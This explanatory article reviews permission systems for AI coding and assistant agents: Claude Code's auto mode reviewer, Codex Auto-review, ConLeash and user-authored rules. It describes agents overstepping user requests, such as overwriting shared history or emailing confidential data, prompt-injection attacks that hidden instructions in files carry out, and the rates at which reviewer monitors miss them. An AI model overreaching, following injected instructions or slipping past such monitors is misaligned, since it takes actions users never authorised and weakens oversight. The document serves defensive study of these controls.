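People whose answers hardly varied needed only about six prompts, which brought the average down to nine.

The 97% is a median, and the model did much worse for many people. About half of the participants (53%) allowed or refused nearly everything, and repeating their first answers was right 93% of the time. The others took the situation into account, and for them the first answer was right only 64.5% of the time. The model cut their errors by 43%, which leaves

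(100% − 64.5%) × (1 − 0.43) = 20%

of predictions wrong. These are the people who stand to gain most from a system that considers the situation.

Apps in the study requested sensitive data about every six seconds, or 14,400 times a day, so even an error rate of 3.2% would mean about 460 wrong decisions a day on one phone. Refusing had no consequences, as in the team's 2015 study, so the refusal rate is probably too high. Wijesekera and colleagues also assumed that no app would try to fool the model.

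### Predicting what people will share with an agent

Phones protect a short list of data types, while an agent may need anything from a passport number to a list of favorite films. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant on a website. For each piece of data a task required, participants chose whether to always share it, share it this once, refuse this once or always refuse.

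The researchers then built a predictor from two parts. One program looked for participants with similar answers, and a language model combined its suggestions with the person's own earlier answers and some personal details, such as age and trust in AI. In a test on 7,563 permanent answers ("always" or "never") from 181 participants, the predictor was right 85.1% of the time. Since 5,244 of the answers were "always", a program that allowed everything would have been right 69% of the time. The predictor allowed 15.2% of the requests that people had refused.

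Without any of a person's earlier answers, predictions were 66.9% accurate, slightly worse than allowing every request. Using answers from one to four earlier tasks raised accuracy to 77.7%. High-confidence predictions were 94.4% accurate but covered just 26% of requests. If an agent needed 50 pieces of data a day and asked about all the uncertain ones, the user would still see 37 prompts a day.

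The test also excluded answers that applied only once, which participants gave to more than half of the requests for data that a task needed. People presumably chose "always" or "never" when they were most certain, so the excluded requests may be harder to predict.

A more basic problem is that people's answers can be wrong. Wu and colleagues included requests for data the task did not need in a quarter of their permission questions, and every question warned participants that this might happen. Participants shared the unneeded data 78% of the time when they mistakenly believed it was necessary, and still shared it 38% of the time when they correctly judged it unnecessary.

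A model that predicts people's answers will copy these mistakes. Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the planted commands, and a perfect predictor of their answers would have approved the same ones. Prediction suits matters of taste, such as which sites may send notifications, because the user's answer is right by definition, but it is a poor way to catch dangers that users overlook.

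### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code's auto mode doesn't try to predict what the user would click. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on March 24 as a preview, and it became available to all users on July 10. Anthropic's engineering post from March describes how it handles an action:

1. Claude Code allows some actions outright, such as reading and searching files, or anything that matches a narrow allow-rule. It suspends rules so broad that they would let any code run.
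2. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo them later.
3. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a second model. This model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the model looks at the action again and reasons through the case before it decides.
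5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the reviewer's decision, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the reviewer directly. A separate program scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if the text looks like an attack.

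Without this material, the reviewer can't tell, for example, whether the agent looked up or made up the number of a job it wants to cancel. But when Anthropic tried including the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls, the reviewer did worse on actions that went beyond the user's request.

### What the error rates mean

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions. One contained harmless actions from its employees' ordinary work. Another contained real agent actions that went further than the user wanted and that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterward.

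| | Quick answer only | With the second look |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (out of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (out of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data missed (out of 1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate corresponds to about 9 of 52 actions, and with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that somebody noticed. If the dangers that nobody noticed are harder to recognize, the reviewer may miss a larger share of them.

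Suppose the reviewer checks 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. At the rates above, it blocks

- 9,990 × 0.4% ≈ 40 harmless actions
- 10 × 83% ≈ 8 dangerous actions.

About two dangerous actions get through, and only one block in six is correct, but most false alarms require nothing from the user because the agent usually finds another way. With manual approval, only 0.1% of prompts would concern a dangerous action. If Claude Code showed the user just these 48 blocked actions, that share would rise to 17%, and the user would have much more reason to read the prompts.

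The quick answer alone would block about 850 harmless actions and 9 dangerous ones. Adding the second look allows about 810 of those harmless actions, but also about one of the dangerous ones. That is probably worthwhile for ordinary coding, but a company that runs an agent on a payment system might prefer to use the quick answer alone.

To do better than the reviewer, a person would have to read all 10,000 requests and refuse at least nine of the ten dangerous ones. A person who refused 13.6% of the dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, would stop one or two.

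Anthropic has changed the reviewer since March. It hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, then strengthened the reviewer against the attacks that had worked. According to Anthropic, the miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come only from fitting the reviewer to known examples. But the attacks were artificial, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use.

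### The comparison of real sessions

In Anthropic's comparison of real sessions, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of sessions with manual approval. Auto mode did better at every severity level Anthropic tested. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

The percentages describe only sessions that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged. If the monitoring flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones (6.3 / 2.4), serious harm would be equally common in both modes. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in either mode.

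Users also choose a mode to suit their work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when a session touches production systems and then checks each action by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions include more of the work that could cause serious harm, and manual approval looks worse than it is. If auto mode sessions contain more actions, however, each session has more chances of serious harm, and comparing the modes by session makes auto mode look worse than it is.

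The grading adds another uncertainty, because a model did it and Anthropic reports no check of its ratings against human ones. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) acknowledges a similar weakness. It used Claude models to classify the output of models from the same family, and notes that language models can favor output like their own. In Anthropic's comparison, the greatest risk is that the grader mistakes a vague instruction for permission, a mistake auto mode's reviewer also makes. The grader would then record the resulting harm as something the user had requested, and the harm would not count toward the 2.4%.

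The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm, though it makes auto mode less likely to be much more dangerous than manual approval is in practice.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's Codex runs most commands in a sandbox without asking. It requests approval only when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary, for example to reach the internet or edit a file elsewhere on the computer. With a setting called Auto-review, a second Codex agent answers these requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

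| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Refused, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, after which the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

The user had to answer three questions instead of 720, mostly because the sandbox removed 93% of the actions from review.

Auto-review approved 99% of the requests it received, compared with the 97% that Claude Code's users approve. In both cases, a high approval rate doesn't show whether the dangerous requests are caught. Trębacz and colleagues used artificial cases to measure detection. Auto-review refused 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection that would have run an attacker's code or sent data out. When they added destructive deletions and data tampering, the refusal rate for actions caused by prompt injection fell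 to 90.2%, though they write that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block.

These figures don't show that Auto-review is better than auto mode, which caught 83% of the overreaching actions in Anthropic's test. That test used real cases, and auto mode did better on artificial ones, catching 94% of attempts to leak data.

OpenAI may have overcounted Auto-review's false alarms. The researchers tested it on requests that users had approved, and counted each refusal as unnecessary. If users approved some dangerous requests without reading them, some of those refusals were correct.

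According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and tool results, and can look up missing facts. It can therefore check details that auto mode's reviewer can't, but it is also exposed to text that an attacker may have written. Three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, interrupt the agent's work. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, which the reviewer checks again with the user's approval included in its input.

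One evaluation has tested both products against prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned it from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each in July 2026. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

Most of that gap comes from the models, not the reviewers. With permission checks turned off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the latest Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent, so its result is weak evidence that it works. Auto-review and the sandbox together cut successful attacks by 69%, which is better evidence that this kind of protection helps. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

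Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. It does not check actions inside the sandbox, and its designers did not intend it to stop a model that deliberately hides what it is doing.

### How the defaults have changed

Auto mode became the default on three Claude Code plans in August 2026. By November, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor started in auto mode on every plan. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

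Claude Code still starts in Manual mode for some uses. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which its publishers checked against the software on November 12, lists three: automated runs without a user present, programs built with Anthropic's developer kit, and use by organizations with a special configuration for US health-privacy law. In automated runs, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program allows it.

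Users can still choose Manual mode, but its prompts for shell commands now include an option that approves the command and switches to auto mode, so someone tired of prompts can end most of them with one click. Switching to auto mode is much safer than turning off all checks, which some users do.

Codex was slower to change, and Auto-review was still off by default in its desktop app in early June.

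### When the agent and the reviewer make the same mistake

A model that reviews an agent's action may misjudge it for the same reason the agent did, such as misunderstanding an ambiguous instruction. Auto mode's reviewer is normally Claude Sonnet 5, which is closely related to the models it checks. If Sonnet 5 is unavailable, the session's own model usually takes over the review, according to Anthropic's documentation.

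Anthropic's design reduces this risk by giving the reviewer different information and a narrower task. The test on overreaching actions also addresses part of the objection, because Claude had proposed all 52 actions and the 17% miss rate therefore already includes cases in which both models made the same mistake. It does not include mistakes that the employees also overlooked. The test used an older reviewer, Sonnet 4.6, and other pairs of models may share more or fewer mistakes.

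A reviewer from a different company might share fewer mistakes with the agent, but it would also have to be accurate. Replacing a reviewer that misses 17% of dangers with an unrelated one that misses 30% would let more of them through. People aren't a fully independent check either, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer of auto mode's misses than they would have if their mistakes were unrelated to its own.

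### When the reviewer misreads consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

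This objection is stronger than the one about shared mistakes, because users know what they meant, while a reviewer has to infer it from a few sentences. Manual approval uses this knowledge if the user reads the prompt.

The rules have since become stricter. According to Anthropic's documentation, users who approve a blocked action must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. A user who writes "You can force-push", meaning overwrite the shared history, must also name the branch, the version of the code affected. Such approval normally covers one action. The reviewer also enforces limits stated in conversation, such as "don't push", until the user lifts them. But when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space, it may drop the message that set the limit. Anthropic advises users who need certainty to store a rule that forbids the action.

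Anthropic has not published a new miss rate for overreaching actions under these rules. A stricter standard of consent should catch more of them, but it will also block more actions the user wanted. An alternative would be to ask the user whenever an action is clearly dangerous and only the consent is in doubt, since only the user knows the answer. This could bring back approval fatigue if such cases are common, but Anthropic doesn't report how often they occur.

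### When users lose track of the work

Users who no longer approve each action may not know what the agent has done. Vorwerck writes that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, usually runs three or four sessions in parallel. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three sets of proposed code changes by morning. When something goes wrong after seven hours of unattended work, the user has much more to reconstruct than after a single command.

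Users learn about the work from manual approval only if they read the prompts, and most people in the studies of coding agents seem to have read few of them carefully. A list of shell commands is also a poor way to learn how a program has changed. Users could learn more in less time by reading the finished code or a summary of the decisions behind it.

That reply depends on people reviewing the finished work carefully, and automation gives them more to review. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans submit about 25% more sets of code changes, although these users may have been more productive to begin with. If the number of sets rises by 25% and reviewers have no extra time, they spend 20% less time on each one on average (1 − 1 / 1.25).

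Some users deal with this by keeping manual approval only for actions that affect other people. The Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all his own coding but switches to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, so that he can read each review before it goes out. The platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a health technology company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

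## Can permission be given in advance or by the user's own act?

Users can give permission in advance or by their own act, but each method covers only part of what an agent does. In the studies so far, people were more willing to give a standing permission when it was narrow and they were responding to a specific request. When they wrote rules for whole kinds of action, they mostly chose to be asked again later. A user's own act, such as picking a file, can replace a prompt, but only for the things the user picks.

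### Rules for whole kinds of action

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested standing rules on 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the request, for example by buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

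The participants used one of three systems:

- With per-action approval, 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- With an automated reviewer, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. This group had 44 people.
- With their own rules, 35 people decided before the day began whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask, or must never act. They set one rule each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five necessary actions, such as looking up travel times, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

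| | Per-action approval | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Participants let 94% of the necessary actions run with per-action approval and 97% with the automated reviewer. The share was also high with rules.

People with their own rules therefore stopped the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less of it than people who reviewed every action (95% confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added people to the rules group later, without random assignment, but the results were similar in the original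 randomized sample.

Most of the rules decided nothing in advance, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 (81%), "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. They saw about seven fewer prompts than people who approved every action, but five of those seven would have been for actions outside the categories, so the rules themselves settled only about two actions per person.

When the assistant asked, people with rules approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. Those who had chosen "never" did not see the prompts, so the people who did may have already been more permissive. That difference can't explain the whole result, because the 39.6% in the table also counts what "never" rules blocked. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's experiment can't test this.

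A firmer rule would have helped with access to private information. Every action in that category was overreach, so choosing "never" would have blocked nothing useful, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. If everyone had, the group would have blocked 54% of all overreach, about as much as people with the automated reviewer did. But participants didn't know what the assistant would ask for, so keeping the choice open was reasonable.

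Overreach is also not always dangerous. Under their rules, 31 people were asked whether the assistant could phone the airport to confirm the flight, and all of them approved. Some travelers would be glad of $12 insurance. Nobody's real money or messages were at stake. Still, the approvals didn't always match the preferences participants had stated when asked about examples of such actions before the simulated day. Participants approved 24 of 56 overreach actions of a kind they had said the assistant should never take on its own.

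Rules might save more time over a longer period. Participants spent about 31 seconds setting them and 98 seconds answering prompts, compared with 142 seconds when they approved each action individually. If later days were similar, the rules would save about 45 seconds a day, though the estimates are too imprecise to show that rules save any time.

A real product would also have to assign each tool to a category. Yan built a program that uses a model to do this from the tool's description. In a simulation, "never" rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have. The experiment with users avoided such errors because Yan had assigned the categories by hand.

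### A choice of scopes

In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) tried narrower permissions. Their program, ConLeash, checks an agent's tool calls before they reach an MCP server. If an agent wants to search a sales folder, an ordinary prompt lets the user allow the search tool once or always. ConLeash also lets the user always allow searches in that file or folder only.

To decide whether to ask, ConLeash goes through these steps:

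1. A language model describes the tool call by four features: where the data comes from (*S*), where it goes (*D*), whether it is sensitive (*T*) and what the call does (*E*), such as reading, writing or deleting.
2. Ordinary code compares this description with each permission the user has given. If *S′*, *D′*, *T′* and *E′* are what a permission covers, the call falls within it when

   *S* ⊆ *S′*, *D* ⊆ *D′*, *T* ⊆ *T′* and *E* ⊆ *E′*.

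The call must not go beyond the permission in any of the four respects. If no permission covers the call, ConLeash shows a prompt with several scopes and can store the user's choice as a new permission.

In ConLeash, permission to read a file in the sales folder also covers reading a second file there, but not deleting that file or reading one in the home folder. Users can also write prohibitions in ordinary language, such as never sending outsiders files from outside the project, and these override every permission. ConLeash tracks sensitive data across steps, so an agent can't get around a prohibition by compressing a secret file before sending it. This addresses sequences of harmless-looking steps, which prompts for single actions handle badly.

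The comparison in step 2 is exact, but it depends on the model's description being correct. Producing that description takes 4.7 seconds per call, while the comparison takes 8 milliseconds.

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 16 people, who each supervised three recorded tasks with it and three with ordinary prompts. In four of the six tasks, the agent went beyond the request, for example by emailing confidential revenue data to outside contractors. People gave a standing permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. Fifteen people preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference. In three more tasks with a live agent, ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions people wrote. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague.

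Only 19% of the rules in Yan's experiment settled anything in advance. People may find it easier to commit to a narrow permission than a broad one, or to decide about a real request than an imagined one. The studies differed in both respects, and in their participants and tasks, so comparing them can't separate these explanations. An experiment could separate them by offering broad and narrow rules both before and during a task.

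The 46.3% shows that people were willing to give scoped permissions, but not that those permissions made them safer. When a call goes beyond its permission, the user gets another prompt and can approve that one carelessly too. The main results don't show how often participants refused such calls. A researcher also moderated each session over video, which may have made people more careful than usual. Thirteen of the 16 had said they normally use "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts.

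### How a wrong rule repeats its error

Wrongly choosing "allow once" lets one bad action run, but storing a wrong rule lets every matching action run without another prompt. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to answer a customer's question about a product. The agent asks to search for prices, and the user chooses "always allow", thinking of the sales folder. Later, the agent searches the home folder, finds sensitive files and emails them with a tool the user has also approved. The host allows this because it compares only tool names.

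To see how often this could happen, the researchers examined 50 real sessions from six developers and judged that 291 of 1,435 tool calls went beyond what the user had authorized. A rule that always allowed the tool would have flagged none of these calls, while ConLeash flagged 278. The comparison favors ConLeash because the researchers used ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. Many of the 291 calls may also have been harmless, such as writing to another project folder. Claude Code's auto mode flagged only six, but it checks for dangerous actions rather than actions outside an earlier permission.

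The better a user is at refusing dangerous requests, the more protection an allow-rule takes away. Suppose a rule lets through 1,000 actions, two of them dangerous. Without the rule, a user who refuses 13.6% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, would let through 1.7 of the two on average, and one who refuses 80% would let through 0.4. In June 2026, nearly half of the users of Claude Code's command-line version had an allow-rule for shell commands.

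Rules that are too strict are easier to notice than rules that are too loose. In Yan's experiment, "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions, and the assistant reported each one as skipped. The ten "allow" rules let 15 cases of overreach run without a prompt. A host could limit such errors by letting permissions expire, as Chrome does with certificate exceptions after a week. ConLeash doesn't yet support time limits such as "allow for today". Michael and Roesner found that research proposals for agent permissions rarely let users change a permission later, while commercial agents generally do.

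A sandbox also sets permissions in advance, although the product's maker usually chooses the default limits. The limits apply to every command, so nobody has to predict what a particular command will do. But an agent that may write to the project folder can still ruin the work in it without triggering a prompt.

### When the user's act is the permission

When someone uploads a photo to a website, the browser opens a window in which they choose the file. The site receives that photo and can't read the rest of the folder. The browser shows no separate permission prompt, because choosing the file grants access to it.

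*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) proposed extending this principle to cameras, location, the clipboard and other resources. In the prototype, apps leave space for buttons that the operating system draws and controls. When the user clicks the camera button, the system takes one picture and passes it to the app. Each additional picture requires another click.

Several safeguards make it harder for an app to fake or steal a click. A button works only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds. The system ignores clicks that a program generates, and an imitation button grants nothing. An app could still trick people, for instance by using real location buttons as the circles in a game of tic-tac-toe.

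Such buttons avoid much of the problem of habituation. Even a user who presses the camera button without thinking does so because they want a picture, whereas an "Allow" button appears in a dialog when the program requests something.

In a survey of 139 people, the most common answer, given by over 40%, was the mistaken one that apps could read the clipboard only when the user pasted something. Roesner and colleagues then showed 186 people screenshots of apps that used the camera, location or text messages. Most thought that an app could not use the camera or send texts until they pressed the relevant button, but that it could get their location without a button press. In all three cases, most wanted access to depend on their own action, though they were less concerned about location. The design therefore matches what most people want and, for the camera and texts, what they already assume.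 But these surveys didn't test how people behave with the buttons, and 83% of the people in the larger survey were men.

### Which permissions need a question

Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *How to Ask For Permission*, ranked four ways of granting permission by how much attention they demand from users. They then assigned each of 83 smartphone permissions to the least demanding one that suited it:

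1. The system grants the permission automatically if the user can easily undo the action or if misuse would only be annoying. This covered 55% of the permissions.
2. The user's own act grants it if the user normally starts the action or can alter it. The act may be choosing from a picker, pressing a button the system controls, or editing and confirming a preview. This covered 23%.
3. A runtime prompt asks for it if neither of these works (16%).
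4. An install-time list asks for it if the app must later act without immediate approval (6%).

In the 20 most popular free iPhone apps, this scheme would have produced an average of one runtime prompt for every four apps. Felt and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary.

They also warn against giving developers two routes to the same permission. Android developers could have their apps send a text through the system's screen or request an install-time permission to send it directly, and they often chose the permission. The same problem can arise with agents, since a file picker protects little if the agent can also read every file with a shell command.

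The scheme is harder to apply to agents because the user starts the task but the agent starts most of the actions. Felt and colleagues point out that buttons and pickers can't cover actions the user didn't start. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* similarly suggests that apps may not need separate dialogs for resources people mostly use interactively, but that background use should have its own authorization. Much of an agent's work resembles background use.

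### Permission buttons in web pages

Google tested a less ambitious version of this idea in Chrome, where websites could include a permission button that the browser controlled. According to Chromium's *Technical README*, the browser still shows its own prompt after the user clicks the button.

The button also gives people a way to change their minds. According to Chrome for Developers' *Rethink web permissions*, Chrome blocks further prompts after a user refuses a request, which makes the refusal hard to reverse. W3C's *Page Embedded Permission Control* (2024) reports that the button raised the success rate of attempts to change such unwanted settings by 250%, to 3.5 times the earlier rate, so the earlier rate must have been below 29%. Grant rates did not fall, and more users chose one-time permission.

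Chrome for Developers' *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element* gives results from three companies in the trial. Zoom had 46.9% fewer errors when accessing a camera or microphone. The property site Immobiliare.it had 20% more successful location requests. At another property site, ZapImóveis, 54.4% of users who had blocked access restored it.

These results suggest that the button helps people grant access they want. They don't show whether it helps people refuse a deceptive site, which could also benefit from a higher success rate. With one-time permissions, the prompt returns on later visits, as it does on Android.

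Chrome has since moved to a separate element for location. MDN's *&lt;geolocation&gt;* describes the element as experimental and lists an option that fetches the user's location as soon as the element appears if they granted permission earlier. With that option, one click can let a site fetch the user's location on later visits without another click.

### "Send this report to Dana"

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Send this report to Dana." An agent that asks before every action might ask permission five times: to search for the report, read it, look up Dana, write a draft and send it. The user has already answered a question only if they, and not the agent, made the choice involved.

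| Decision | The user's act grants it if | The user's act doesn't cover it if |
|---|---|---|
| Which file | They attached the report or chose it in a picker | The agent searched for "report" and took the newest match |
| Which Dana | They picked her from their contacts | The agent found an address in an old email |
| Which tool | They pressed "Send" in an email window | The agent uploaded the report and created a public link |
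| What else to send | They saw the finished message | The agent added another file or copied in a colleague |

If the user makes all these choices, the host can grant the agent permission to send the chosen file to the chosen address once, then check the agent's tool call against that permission. If the report contains hidden instructions to copy an outsider on the message and the agent follows them, the host can block the message because the user never chose that address. This check works even if the agent doesn't recognize the attack. It can't help if the user picked the wrong Dana or if the report contains something the recipient shouldn't see.

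If the user only types a request to send a file to Dana, they have said what they want without identifying a particular file or address. Roesner and colleagues proposed that a spoken command such as "Take a picture" could grant access to the camera. This works because the system can give the phrase a fixed meaning, but "Dana" might match three contacts. If the agent picks one and the host treats the user's request as permission to use that address, the agent has in effect approved its own choice.

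A preview of the finished message would cover most of these gaps, because the user could check the file, the full address and the text, and correct any of them before pressing "Send". Felt and colleagues describe a similar iOS screen, where an app could compose a text message but only the user could send it. For the report, one preview could replace the prompts for drafting the message and sending it. The agent would still have to search the user's files and contacts to fill in the preview. Narrow standing permission, such as permission to read the reports folder and look up contacts, could cover that without further prompts.

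For a report that goes out every week, the user could also allow the agent to send files from that folder to Dana's address without a preview. But if the agent chose the wrong report, the user might not find out until Dana complained.

Pickers become impractical for large tasks. To send 40 invoices to 40 customers, the user would have to choose 40 files and 40 addresses, which is much of the agent's work. A preview of all 40 pairs would take fewer steps, but the user would have to read a long list to find one wrong address.

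### How many prompts each approach removes

The available figures count different things, so they can't show which approach removes the most prompts.

| Approach | Measured effect | Decisions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for kinds of action | 39% fewer prompts than per-action approval | Everything in a category set to "ask" |
| Choice of scopes | 41.9% of tool calls in the 16-person study ran under an earlier permission | First requests and calls beyond the chosen scope |
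| Sandbox | 93% of the 10,000 Codex actions in OpenAI's example needed no review | Actions that reach outside the sandbox |
| Pickers and system-controlled buttons | 62% of 143 resource uses in popular Android apps directly followed a user's action | Choices the agent makes and actions it starts |
| Permission buttons in web pages | The user starts the prompt but still has to answer it | Whether to grant access |

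The 62% comes from Roesner and colleagues' review of 100 apps in 2011. The share is probably much lower for agents, because people use them to avoid doing each step themselves.

Scoped permissions would still leave regular interruptions. ConLeash flagged 278 calls in real sessions, or between five and six per session, not counting any first requests or false alarms. Users could reduce that number by choosing wider scopes, but this would let more unintended actions through.

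The prompts most worth keeping are those for actions with serious or irreversible effects where the agent chose the file, recipient or tool. An automated reviewer can block some of these actions as dangerous. But if two colleagues are called Dana and either could plausibly be the intended recipient of a report, the host has to ask the user which one to send it to.
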